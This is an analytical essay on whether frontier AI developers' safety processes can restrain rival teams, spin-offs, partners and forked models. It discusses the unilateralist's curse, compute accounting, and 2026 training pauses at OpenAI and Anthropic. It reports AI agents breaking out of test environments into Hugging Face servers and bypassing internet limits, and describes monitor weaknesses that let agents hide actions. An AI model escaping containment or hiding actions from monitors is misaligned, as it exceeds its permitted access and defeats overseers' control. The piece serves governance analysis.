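# Whether an AI developer's safety process can restrain rival teams, spin-offs and modified copies

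## What a safety process can control, and how work escapes it

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, now have internal procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. A developer's central safety process is the body that makes or prepares those decisions, together with its rules. A restraint is an agreed limit on building, using or releasing some capability. People who think a restraint is mistaken can try to continue the restricted work in another team, at a partner company, at a company of their own, or with a copy of a model that is already public. Whether the developer can stop them, and to what extent, depends on what it controls and whether they still need those things.

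Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first of these procedures in September 2023. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, counts 11 companies that have since adopted something similar in its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. The executives can therefore side with a team they favour over the advisory group without breaking any rule.

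### Restraints on release and restraints on building

OpenAI's framework covers dangerous capabilities in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. The main restraint on a model at the "High" threshold is that OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. In cybersecurity, "High" also brings conditions on large-scale use by OpenAI's own staff. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

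Google places fewer limits on development. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, so the company may use and develop the model internally without them. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the safeguards must also be in place before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. At the development stage, Google does require adequate security for the weights, the numbers learned in training, which, with the code, make up the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, treats a promise to stop development as a separate item. That seems right, since a company can promise to hold back a release without promising to stop work.

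Work escapes more easily from a restraint on release than from a restraint on building. If a process restrains only release, the model already exists when the dispute starts, the team knows how to make it, and only one decision keeps it from the public. Google restrained release in this way when it refused to release a chatbot, and two of its engineers responded by founding Character.AI. A restraint on building leaves people who quit with less to take, but it is harder to check, because a release is public and only those who run the computers can see a training run.

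In 2026 OpenAI moved towards restraints on building models. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

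### The six levers

A developer has six means of control over the people who work on its models: release sign-off, compute, access to weights and code, money, employment and contracts.

Release sign-off is the simplest control. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026). Sign-off takes little effort, but it restrains only people who need the company's servers, brand and customers to reach the public.

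Compute is the processing work needed to train or run a model, measured in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. Frontier training needs so much of it that a team would struggle to hide a large run from whoever allocates the chips. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure is OpenAI's own, and the company built the system for misbehaving models rather than disobedient staff. It would presumably stop a dissenting team's job just as fast, but only after someone with authority decided to intervene.

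Developers control access to weights and code through security engineering. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists plans it published in October 2024: no standing access to weights, temporary access only after a written justification and a colleague's approval, and clearance levels for knowledge of training techniques. The clearance levels are unusual because they are meant to restrict know-how as well as files. Such controls offer limited protection against a company's own experts, and in May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that its security standard at the time had to withstand.

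A developer can use money to control work, through budgets, hiring and shares that staff lose if they leave early. This works best on people with no other backer. Well-known researchers often have one. Neolabs are evidence of this: they are recent, independent AI research companies, usually with founders from large developers.

Employment lets managers reassign, promote or dismiss staff. It is probably also a developer's best way to monitor them, because colleagues notice what a team is doing long before outsiders can. Anthropic has a policy that protects staff from retaliation when they report breaches of its safety rules, and in early 2026 it added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. A developer loses most of this when someone who knows about a problem, or someone who needs watching, resigns.

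A developer can use confidentiality clauses, licences and partner agreements to bind people it neither employs nor funds. But a contract can't physically prevent a breach. To enforce it, the developer has to notice the breach, prove it and persuade a court, and by then the capability may already have spread.

### Four ways round a restraint

A rival team is a group inside the same company, its parent or a partner that pursues a capability the safety process restrains. Partner companies need separate treatment because they have their own managers and often a contractual right to the technology. A spin-off is a new company whose founders left a developer, with or without the developer's consent. A fork is a separately maintained copy of a model or its code that someone other than the original developer has changed. Forks usually start from open weights, which anyone may download.

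| Route | What the group has in hand | Levers that still work | Levers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival team in the same company | The company's compute, weights, code and know-how | All six, if leadership will use them | None, unless leadership sides with the team |
| Partner company | Its own staff and money, often its own compute, and any weights and code already handed over | Contract; access to later weights and code; compute, if the developer supplies it | Sign-off on the partner's own releases, money, employment |
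| Spin-off | Know-how, outside money, rented compute | Contract, as far as courts enforce it; access to weights and code | Sign-off, compute, money, employment |
| Fork | The weights and often the code | Contract, in the form of a licence, against users the developer can find | The other five |

A spin-off starts at a disadvantage. It has lost the compute and the weights and must train a model again, though its founders know which approaches worked and which did not. The size of this disadvantage is disputed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that an efficient newcomer can overcome the advantages of capital and hardware. The paper relies on DeepSeek's own account of its efficiency, and DeepSeek was not a spin-off from a frontier developer. Still, if a company without a frontier developer's know-how could come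 close to the frontier on a smaller budget, founders who have that know-how should find it easier.

A developer cannot recall open weights once other people have downloaded them, and those people can make a modified copy, or fork, without repeating the original training. Changing a model's behaviour by further training usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has a great many modified versions.

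Work that escapes a safety process can also weaken that process. Google's framework allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it judges whether a release is acceptable, because one more release adds little risk if those models are as capable and have few safeguards. Google also states that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. Each point is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that one release by a spin-off, or of a modified copy, can give the original developer grounds to loosen its own safeguards.

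### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project can go ahead even if nobody involved is reckless or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can launch a project alone. Each agent estimates the project's value with some error. If the project is harmful, most will see that and hold back, but it still goes ahead if a single agent overestimates its value badly enough. The most optimistic agent therefore decides for the whole group, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the goods were worth.

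Let *p* be the chance that one agent misjudges a harmful project as good, and *n* the number of agents able to act. The chance that one agent correctly holds back is 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.1, a lone team goes wrong 10% of the time. The chance that at least one team goes wrong is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, for five teams and 65% for ten, even though each team is as careful as the lone one. Adding one spin-off that is as error-prone as its parent raises the risk from 10% to 19%. Forks are worse, because *n* becomes the number of people who have the file and the skill to change it. If 5,000 people could each do the harmful thing and one in a thousand would misjudge it, the formula gives a risk of more than 99%.

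In the paper, *p* depends on the size of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues assume that agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then goes ahead with a project whose true value is −1 about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. A *p* of 0.1 corresponds to a slightly worse project, with a true value of about −1.3. The curse is therefore strongest for moderately harmful projects, because almost nobody is tempted by an obvious disaster.

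All these figures assume that teams judge independently, but AI teams don't, because they read the same papers, run similar tests and hire from one another. If ten teams always made the same judgment, the risk would stay at 10%. If they split into two independent groups whose members always agreed, the risk would be 19%, the same as for two teams. So 65% is too high for teams whose errors tend to coincide. But the model also leaves out self-interest, and a founder who would get rich from a release probably has a higher *p* than an impartial judge. The figures show how the number of actors affects the risk, but they are not forecasts.

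The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one member can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group blocks too much. If any of five reviewers can stop a release, and each independently misjudges a good model as dangerous 10% of the time, the company will hold back 41% of its good models. People who leave a developer because they think its safety process is too cautious therefore have a plausible complaint, though they may be wrong.

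### Remedies, and doubts about them

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One of the three ways they suggest of doing this is to share evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. That helps, but people who know the same facts can still disagree, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous.

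Another remedy is for each agent to correct for the curse privately, by estimating what the project is probably worth assuming everyone else has looked at it and declined. In the paper's example, where projects are worth nothing on average and the errors are as large as the real differences between projects, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. The paper questions whether real people can do this calculation.

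The last approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote. Where a vote is impossible, each member might act only if a majority would probably approve. Under a central safety process, teams within one company defer in this way. The weakness is that anyone who leaves the company no longer has a duty to defer, and there may be no wider body to take over. The paper notes that national law has the same weakness, because the most permissive country can decide for the rest.

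Another problem with voting is that if only those able to carry out a project can vote, the electorate excludes everyone who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to do it. A vote among frontier AI developers, for example, would include only people who had already chosen to build frontier models.

The authors do not claim that history supports their case. Much progress came from mavericks, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would have stayed silent if he had deferred to colleagues with the same clearance. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much further, arguing that conformity, loyalty and punishment already hold dissenters back, and that where real danger exists, as with weapons, people know it and argue from the specific harm. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s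 Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually manage the problem. For example, a chemist may send a doubtful drug candidate forward because many later tests exist to catch it. His exceptions are rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three. Armstrong's position is stronger, at least for a capability that nobody can withdraw after release, because the forum post assumes that the danger is widely understood, and people arguing over a restraint usually disagree about the danger itself.

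### Leaving in order to be stricter

Some dissenters leave because they find the safety process too weak. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with such concerns. A rule that stopped anyone from leaving would also have kept them at OpenAI.

A stricter newcomer makes things safer only if it makes the other developers careful enough to offset the risk it adds. If a developer with *p* = 0.1 is joined by a more careful one with *p* = 0.05, the chance that at least one proceeds wrongly rises from 10% to 14.5%, because either one can now make that mistake. The chance falls below 10% only if the newcomer's example or pressure lowers the first developer's *p* to about 5%.

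There is some evidence of such influence. The 11 companies in GovAI's count adopted their frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and GovAI says these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is unclear how many of the companies would have written one anyway. A policy can also become less strict over time. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and clarified in April that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it.

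*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race between two developers, either of which could cause a disaster that ruins both. If a developer trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's, expecting a worse disaster gives it more reason to move first. The most worried developers then race the fastest, even if their own safety work is not good enough. This result depends on the developer believing that its safeguards are better than its rival's, and people who leave a company to be stricter about safety are likely to hold that belief.

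## How OpenAI and Anthropic halted their own teams' work in 2026

A developer's own teams depend on it for chips, model weights and salaries, so a safety process that cannot stop them has little chance of stopping a partner or a spin-off. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some of their own research on safety grounds, though neither was dealing with a rebellious team. OpenAI acted mostly because its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, had escaped from the closed environments in which it trained and tested them. Anthropic mainly wanted better security before it trained its next model. The halts are therefore good evidence of how quickly a developer can stop work when its leaders want to, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the leaders sided with a team that wanted to continue.

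### Who can stop a training run

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides whether to halt work, and the board can reverse that decision. The duty to halt begins when a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a user gives it only a broad goal. Because the duty depends on the model and not on the size of the job, it should cover internal use and small experiments once a model is Critical. It does not cover a team working with weaker models, or on a training method that might later produce a Critical one.

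Anthropic's leaders, like any company's, can stop a training run of any size, but Anthropic removed its original promise to do so when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Google's Frontier Safety Framework limits release and some high-risk internal use, but it lets a team keep training and experimenting with a dangerous model if the weights are secure enough.

OpenAI's staff can report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take proportionate corrective action. Anthropic also has reporting channels and bans retaliation. Both companies leave the penalty to management, which is a problem if management approved the breach. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI,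 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A breach of the voluntary policy therefore does not necessarily breach Anthropic's commitments to the state.

### OpenAI's halts in July and August

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which ran separate jobs in closed-off spaces. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from producing output in the research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools with internet access.

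OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how teams resumed work. The company soon restored a narrower way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one, letting some resume under new controls and requiring changes to others. The central safety process didn't have to track down every risky job, because it had closed a service that many jobs depended on and each team had to qualify before restarting.

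OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August but did not give the start or end date. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the start of the pause to July.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it halted work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. This may have been the first time that a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs first (alignment means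 making AI systems behave as people intend). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, and it released Astra on 3 September.

While OpenAI's largest run was paused, smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the pause had not halted all research. It said it used the smaller runs to observe how its models behaved and to test its safeguards. But researchers also learn from small runs which methods work, and they can use those lessons in the next large run. The August halt might have barely affected a rival team at an early stage that was experimenting with small models.

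OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its frontier research. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the company had spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the hack, not counting the lost time.

The August measures also let people below the leadership stop a job. In OpenAI's new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of output and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If those checks find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

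The monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, regardless of the experiment's size, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This closed a gap in OpenAI's previous monitoring, which had concentrated on large frontier runs and internal deployments and had missed some other work with tools. The monitoring takes a lot of compute, roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run trained models) that it covers. It is limited as a check on people because the monitors look for misbehaving models, and a team that pursued forbidden research with a well-behaved model might never set them off.

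### The September halt

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed the limits on its internet access. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours. The people in charge of the run wanted to follow the rules but were unsure what the rules required. A team that wanted to keep its run going could exploit the same uncertainty.

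OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and internal tool use with its most capable models. For those models, this halt was wider than the August one, because it included evaluations and tool use and OpenAI announced no exemption for small experiments. Before the pause could end, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others. OpenAI also abandoned the model it had been training in the affected run. That is a heavier loss than a delay, and if developers did this regularly, teams would have a reason to take care over their own safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) linked the second halt to the failure of the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack.

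OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference on 29 September, while the pause was still in force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. It cancelled the release of a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it judged unreliable and which often ignored instructions. OpenAI therefore restrained both building and release within a few weeks, while continuing to sell models that had passed its checks.

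OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of "11 days", which would put its start on 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first. It decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so most teams may have stopped for less than 11 days. The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed.

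During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which the company fixed before it restarted training. It also said that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

There is independent evidence that the monitoring had been weaker than OpenAI supposed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one of them would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,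 but they said they had not verified the fixes. An engineer who knew the system well could presumably have used some of these weaknesses too.

Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It will also decide for itself when to restart.

### Anthropic's delays and the 14-day rule

Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. It took a larger step on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress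 on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He had made a similar point in October about Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June, probably losing much of a lead of several months. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than halting it. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks that developers can build it safely.

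During the delay, Anthropic also restrained its research by reassigning staff. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A dissenting team would find this hard to get around, because a project that loses its senior engineers slows down even if it keeps its chips. The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make it harder for hackers to steal weights and techniques. These restrictions should also reduce what departing employees can take with them, apart from what they remember.

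On the same day, Amodei announced another restraint, which he called an experiment. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more capable. It may use the model immediately for research on alignment, security and safety. The rule addresses the possibility that each model will help build its successor so quickly that safety work falls behind. Amodei also wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

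The 14-day rule bars a new model from capabilities research but lets the researchers keep working, so its effect depends on how much better the new model is than the last one. If a developer needed 90 days to build each new model with the help of the previous one, and no useful capabilities research happened during the wait, each cycle would take 104 days and progress would slow by about 13%. The real figure must be lower, because the researchers can keep using the older model in the meantime. In November, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A 13% slowdown would offset only a small part of that increase. The rule may be more useful as practice, since it requires Anthropic to decide which projects count as capabilities research and to keep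 a new model away from them.

### What outsiders can check

A programmer who writes the blog Tech Trenches has attacked the Anthropic delay because outsiders cannot tell whether it happened. The plan to begin in November was internal, outsiders will not see when pretraining actually starts, and Anthropic alone judges when its security and alignment are good enough. The blogger made the same complaint about the 14 days. Amodei suggested that an outside evaluator could judge whether work counts as capabilities or safety, but he did not say that anyone would check the wait, log the jobs that used the new model or publish the log.

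The complaint about the date is a little too strong, as the blogger partly concedes. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its prospectus, dated 26 October, disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. The prospectus also listed the delay as a commercial risk, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Both descriptions can be true, since a delay would hardly restrain the company if it lost nothing by waiting. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they were also about to join major stock indexes, which forces some funds to buy.

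OpenAI's halts are open to the same criticism. The company gave no exact dates for its two-week pause, and it announced the end of the September pause three weeks late. It deserves credit for its detailed account of the September failure, but it chose what to publish and when. More broadly, Mowshowitz doubts whether any required report or audit will be effective. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports have been revealing, sometimes embarrassingly so, because the companies wrote them in good faith. He cannot see how to specify a report that a less willing company couldn't easily game.

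### Accounting for compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a developer slow its capabilities research by giving it a smaller share of compute, and publish accounts to prove it. Outsiders could then audit the developer's use of chips rather than its intentions. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of the developer's compute without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The developer can keep earning money from its chips while it slows down, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a complete halt.

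The company first logs every job, including the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the period. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code, the data, the agent that started the job, if there was one, and any other jobs or agents that the job started. For inference, it records which model ran, who called it and how much text it handled, and keeps a transcript unless an agreement with the customer forbids storing one. Auditors need the links between jobs to trace work back because an agent may start work that no human directly ordered.

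In the second step, the company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip, and sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count anything with some positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, producing training data, training more capable models and any inference that supports these. They admit that they cannot define the category precisely. Their test is whether a company could make large gains in capability using compute from outside the category. If it couldn't, some borderline cases do little harm.

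The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle. In one sample account, a developer that is not pacing uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for monitors that look for misuse and 4% for other research, and leaves 7% idle. The remaining 2% is customer traffic that the developer later uses in training. This 2% and the 64% for capabilities research presumably make up the 66% in the main illustration.

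The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its likely mistakes, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that its auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, for example 30, with larger projects more likely to appear. If mislabelled projects use 5% of the compute in the sampled category, the chance that at least one of them appears among 30 is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If they use only 1%, the chance is 26% in one disclosure, but about 84% over six. Catching a mislabelled project that appears in the sample still depends on the company describing it honestly.

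Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these accounts through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. As a side benefit, they expect that a chief executive and a board who have to sign such accounts will want to be very sure of what their own staff are doing. In the last step, a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

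The proposal would largely answer the complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait. The log records which model ran, who ran it and what research it fed into, which are the facts needed to check the wait. Dean and Larsen discuss such waits in a supplement.

They also argue that the basic version is not robust enough, because a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. For example, a company could label a capabilities project as safety work, or use someone else's chips, which a log of its own chips would not cover. Executives may lie, or may persuade themselves that a doubtful classification is fine. Employees may also conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Outside compute and internal conspiracies are both closely related to the problem of rival teams, since a partner company or a friendly cloud provider can supply the compute, and the conspirators are themselves a secret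 rival team.

### What an error of 6% could hide

With additional measures, Dean and Larsen claim, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even against determined cheating. In their summary of the claim, they don't say what the 6% is a percentage of, which makes a large difference. The possible readings below assume a developer with a million H100-equivalent chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed.

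| If 6% is a share of | Chips unaccounted for | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 60,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 48 days |
| Capabilities research without pacing (66% of compute) | 39,600 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 73 days |
| Capabilities research with pacing (20% of compute) | 12,000 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 241 days |

The first row is 60,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 operations a second, multiplied by the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. A run of that size would exceed 10^26 operations, a threshold that some laws use to define a frontier model, and would be far larger than the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If three A100s equal one H100, that is about 8,300 H100s, or about a seventh of the hidden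 fleet.

The hidden run would still be smaller than the largest runs of 2026. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips, and the hidden 60,000 would need about 16 months for it. So on the widest reading, the error leaves room for a secret frontier-scale run, but probably not for one that would be the largest to date.

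Hiding that many chips inside the log would also be hard. In the paced illustration, 29% of compute is left after capabilities research and customer service. If the 60,000 chips were in that remainder, they would make up about a fifth of it, and a random sample of 30 projects from it would miss them about one time in a thousand. The greater danger is that someone describes the project falsely, passes it off as customer traffic, or runs it on chips that never enter the log.

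An error of 6% is probably acceptable when the accounts are used to slow a whole company. If the developer reports using 20% of its compute for capabilities research and the truth is 26%, it has still cut that share by 61% instead of 70%. The same error could make the accounts useless for enforcing a ban on one particular capability, because the forbidden project might use less compute than the margin of error. A fine-tuning project, which adjusts an existing model with a little further training, would need only a tiny fraction of 60,000 chips. Compute accounting is therefore promising for verifying pacing but can't reliably show that no rival team exists. For that, a developer needs people who know what the computing jobs are for and are willing to tell someone.

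### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, the day its frontier training resumed, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. Tomek Korbak had worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on alignment. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, and that some of the violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It did not say what the information was or who received it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

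The background to the dismissals was METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR's staff, and a Redwood Research employee working for METR, spend six days in its offices studying how its agents had behaved. Korbak, the visitors' technical contact, later wrote that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a published letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's explanation that the three were fired because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

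OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes. The Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* gives the statement at length. OpenAI added that it was completing contracts with outside assessors and still intended to embed them in the company.

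There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. A developer that opens its offices to assessors needs rules about what its staff may hand over, and a leak of training methods would give competitors and spin-offs the know-how that a safety process is meant to contain. The researchers' public record also supports the company's case to some extent, because OpenAI had evidently tolerated open criticism up to 11 September. All three had been posting about the dangers of AI for weeks, and on that day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that it allowed him to say so, as The Straits Times reported.

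The researchers think the dismissals, and the way OpenAI talked about them, have made colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Suppose an engineer learns that a team is continuing a run that the safety process has halted. The engineer could tell a manager, but the manager may have approved it. An outside assessor would be the natural person to tell, but OpenAI has just dismissed its main technical contact with its assessors, by his account partly because of how he dealt with them. Without knowing what he did wrong, the engineer cannot tell which disclosures are safe, so the cautious choice is to say nothing. Whistleblower laws protect some reports, but people usually have to rely on them after losing their jobs.

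OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for not explaining further, which is a fair reason not to discuss the three individuals. It could still publish a rule on what staff may tell an assessor without permission, and name someone outside the research leadership to hear disputes about it. The rule would protect OpenAI's secrets better than a dismissal that nobody can interpret, and would disrupt its work much less than an 11-day pause.

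## Microsoft and OpenAI: a partner with the same model

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019, has invested billions of dollars in it, and holds rights to the models OpenAI trains. It can therefore run a frontier model on its own servers, with staff who do not answer to OpenAI's safety process. To restrain this arrangement, the two companies set up a joint board to review models before release and signed a contract that reportedly kept Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Microsoft bypassed the board in late 2022. It seems to have kept to the contract until October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to lift the limit.

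### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft described its joint board with OpenAI, the Deployment Safety Board, in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, written for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. Once a model reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on, the board was to review it before its first release or its use in a later product.

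For each review, staff at both companies prepared detailed files on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The files covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders. The review also examined what the model could do. Microsoft alone then reviewed the safety of the finished product.

Microsoft reported that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint process. But in describing the process, Microsoft did not say who sat on the board, how the members reached a decision, or what would happen to a company that went ahead without a decision. The last omission is the most serious, because a partner that disagrees with a review needs a reason to obey it. The order of the reviews also favoured Microsoft, which had the final say on its own products.

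A joint board can do a lot to prevent dangerous releases if both companies obey it. If two developers each wrongly judge a dangerous model safe 10% of the time, independently, the chance that it gets released is 19% when either can act alone and 1% when both must approve. The real benefit would be smaller because both companies read the same files, so their errors would not be independent. A second veto would also hold back more good models.

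### The test in India

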